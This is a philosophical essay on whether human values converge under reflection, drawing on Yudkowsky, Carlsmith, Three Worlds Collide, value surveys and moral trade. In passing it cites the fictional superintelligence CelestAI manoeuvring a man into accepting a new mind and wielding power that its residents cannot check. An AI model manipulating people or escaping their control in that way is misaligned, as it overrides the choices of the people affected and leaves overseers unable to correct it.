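Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* warns about machines with slightly wrong values, and Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) extends that warning to human beings. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary cases but disagree completely when something very powerful looks for the best possible case by one of them. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with railway lines around San Francisco. A passenger can take any train between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but farther on one line goes to Richmond and another goes the opposite way to Warm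 Springs.

This argument applies to people as well as machines. Two of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future are endless repetition of one perfect experience and life inside experience machines, yet some of Carlsmith's friends approve of such futures. If they still approved after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards a machine that wants only paperclips. Even people who agreed that only pleasure matters might come to favour slightly different kinds of ideal pleasure, and each might think the others' choice nearly worthless.

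Carlsmith calls the idea that reflection would bring his friends and Yudkowsky into agreement "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". But he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they were in control, and he doesn't conclude that everyone's ideal world would be worthless to everyone else. He warns that the argument for that conclusion, if nobody questions its premises, leads to distrust even of oneself, since a person who trusted only values identical to their own could not trust their later self after reading a book that changed them slightly.

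Whether small differences in values are disastrous depends on the kind of difference. Suppose Dana and Eli each design a world by dividing 100 units of effort between pleasure and achievement. Dana scores a world by adding 0.55 points for each unit of pleasure and 0.45 for each unit of achievement. Eli does the reverse. Given complete control, Dana puts everything into pleasure and Eli puts everything into achievement. Their worlds have nothing in common, yet Dana gives her own world 55 points and Eli's 45. If Eli got his way, she would still get 82 per cent of the value she could have had.

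Now suppose Eli thinks neither good is worth anything without the other, so he scores a world by multiplying the two amounts. He would divide the effort equally between the two goods. The resulting world scores 50 on Dana's scale, 9 per cent less than the 55 her favourite scores. Her favourite is a world of pure pleasure, which scores 100 × 0 = 0 on his scale, so he would lose everything if she decided.

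The ruinous differences in this example come from leaving something out altogether, as in Yudkowsky's examples. Katja Grace, a researcher Carlsmith quotes, makes a similar point about faces. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but image generators that get faces slightly wrong don't usually omit the nose. People who give novelty or truth a little less weight than Yudkowsky does could probably design a future he would enjoy. People who give them no weight may be rare, but the friends Carlsmith describes seem to be examples.

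### Two endings for the same story

*Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's 2009 novella, lets readers compare two futures. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and consider this the essence of goodness. The Superhappies, who are much more powerful than humanity, have abolished their own suffering and can't bear to let anyone else suffer. They propose to change all three species so that each takes on some of the others' values, which would include removing humans' ability to feel pain.

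The story has two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity accepts the bargain. In the one Yudkowsky labels the "True Ending", crew members overpower their captain and blow up a star to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity. They know many people in the star's system won't escape in time.

Yudkowsky says *Three Worlds Collide* was "widely popular and widely criticized". According to the story's analysis page on All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions was to think the Normal Ending was better than the True Ending. The page treats this as a failure of the story, since the title "True Ending" suggests that the author meant readers to prefer that ending.

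Different readings of the story explain some of this split, but baselines can't, because everyone is choosing between the same two futures. One reader thought present-day people had more in common with the Superhappies than with the story's humans, who, by this reader's account, rape each other and deliberately put their children through painful experiences. Another answered that both claims were plainly wrong. More information would not resolve a third reader's complaint. The Superhappies would change too, perhaps as much as humanity, but this reader thought humans would lose more than they gained.

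These readers used the same website and had read many of the same essays, so their disagreement suggests that even quite similar people differ about whether it is worth suffering to remain who they are. But a reader might reject the True Ending because it kills people, without wanting to become anything like a Superhappy.

### What surveys have found

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers. About 77 per cent of those who answered the question said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13 per cent said they would. They were almost evenly split on immortality, with 45 per cent choosing it and 41 per cent refusing. Slightly more than half thought uploading would kill a person, while 28 per cent thought the person would survive.

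Philosophers have thought about these questions for longer than most people, so their split over immortality counts against the idea that a little reflection produces agreement. But the survey did not specify what kind of immortality it meant. A philosopher who imagined being unable to die might refuse it, while another with exactly the same values might accept it after imagining excellent health and the option to die. The answers about uploading suggest that many philosophers would refuse CelestAI's offer regardless of what they thought of living among ponies.

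The wider public seems less eager to live for a very long time. In *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. About 56 per cent said they would not want the treatments and 38 per cent said they would. Yet roughly two thirds thought most other people would want them, so many misjudged what others wanted. In *Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2021), Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 adults about a treatment that would let them live for ever. In every age group, more people said they would refuse it than accept it.

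People also seem reluctant to let machines into the parts of life that CelestAI manages most closely. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, about two thirds said AI should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three quarters said the same about advising people on their faith in God. The respondents were thinking of much weaker machines than CelestAI, and some may have objected only because they expected bad advice.

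The psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz examined more general values in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011). Their three datasets covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to independence, close relationships and competence. Conformity was the main value on which people within a country agreed with each other but differed from people elsewhere.

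This supports the hope that humans want roughly the same things, but the categories are very broad. Two people who both rank independence highly might disagree about whether Lars has any left after CelestAI manoeuvres him into asking for a new mind. Equestria has plenty of close relationships, but readers argue about whether they are the kind that people value.

Trends over time raise a similar difficulty. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, the World Values Survey shows societies moving from traditional towards secular values as they industrialise, and later from a concern with survival towards self-expression. This might be because people are becoming wiser, but it might also be because such values suit industrial economies or because powerful countries put pressure on others. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation after years of pressure from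 the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A survey would show that they agree with other Americans, but not whether they came to agree by reflection.

The surveys show that people do not already want the same future, but no survey can show what they would want after thinking for a thousand years and learning everything a superintelligence could teach them. People who now say they would refuse to live to 120 might change their minds if they were still healthy at 110, and those who say they would accept might still want to.

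### Trade between people who don't converge

People who never agree may still be able to make a deal. The Superhappies' bargain changes everybody's values, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are more interested in moral trade, in which people keep their values and exchange what matters less to them for what matters more. If Annie cares mostly about recycling and Bob about litter, he can agree to recycle if she agrees not to drop litter, and both will think the world has improved.

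The gains from compromise could be enormous in a future with many galaxies. Suppose most people want a comfortable human civilisation, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted, even if the minority was very small. Other groups could combine their aims. People who care only about bliss and those who care mostly about wisdom might build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.

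Dana and Eli could make a deal of this kind. She loses very little in his mixed world, while he loses everything in hers, so he could offer her a lot to accept his and still be better off. A machine that recorded only which world each of them preferred would not detect that this deal was possible.

Trade works less well between people who each want to use all available resources in their own way. Two religious groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can't compromise by worshipping both, even though they seem to have more in common with each other than either does with an environmentalist. More wealth might not make people generous enough to solve the problem. According to Forethought, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

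Trade also makes threats possible. If Bob can't bear cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he pays her. Whether he pays or refuses, he is worse off because she knows what he cares about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that threats carried out on even a small scale could destroy most of the value of the future, since some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. They are still more hopeful about trade than about universal agreement. MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would have less than 1 per cent of the value it could have, and arguments of this kind helped to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

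All of this assumes that the people who disagree have something to bargain with. Carlsmith points out that people have never needed identical values to live together, partly because nobody has had enough power to rearrange everything to suit themselves. CelestAI has that power. The aliens she harvests can't offer her anything she couldn't take, and once people have uploaded, they can't threaten to leave. She gives her residents what they value because Hanna built her to, and they couldn't make her continue if she stopped.

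### Whether private worlds solve the problem

If people want different lives, the simplest solution seems to be giving each person their own world. Alicorn could have her flute at once, Peer could carve his table legs, and nobody would have to become a pony. This would settle most disputes about taste, and many about well-being as long as each adult chose only for themselves.

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered giving each person a private world run on their own wishes, but decided against starting there. A machine that consulted humanity as a whole could later divide the universe into private worlds if people wanted that. But if people started in worlds run only on individual wishes, they would have no way to change the arrangement together, so the programmers would have to get every rule right on the first attempt, including the rule about who counts as an individual.

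Infants show how hard that is. A six-month-old baby doesn't wish to become an adult. If a machine followed only the baby's wishes, and made the baby smarter so that it could pursue them, the result might be an immensely capable being that never developed into anything like a human adult. Most people would think the machine had done something terrible to the child. Someone who believed strictly in private worlds might answer that what happened to the child was not other people's concern.

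The same problem arises with anyone an owner creates. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would turn out to care about fairness, even after their values were extrapolated. The other 80 per cent might then approve a rule letting people do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Its supporters would lose nothing. The 20 per cent who cared about fairness would each have a pleasant world but would know what was happening in the other worlds.

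They could try to pay the torturers to stop, but then anyone who wanted money could create victims and wait for an offer. To prevent this, everyone would need to live under at least one common rule about how to treat the minds they make. People who disagree about whether CelestAI wronged Butterscotch by designing her for Light Sparks would disagree about what that rule should be, and they couldn't each have their own version of it.

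Private worlds also can't satisfy people who want the company of others. Yudkowsky wants humankind to stay together, and he can't have that if most people move away, however much space there is.

Cyberspace already offered people private worlds. Timothy's parents lived in one with their fellow Catholics, and Caroline could have had a planet to herself, with any rules she liked. She risked everyone's world partly because of what Prime Intellect had done to the aliens and what had become of the wireheads, neither of which she could have fixed from her own planet.
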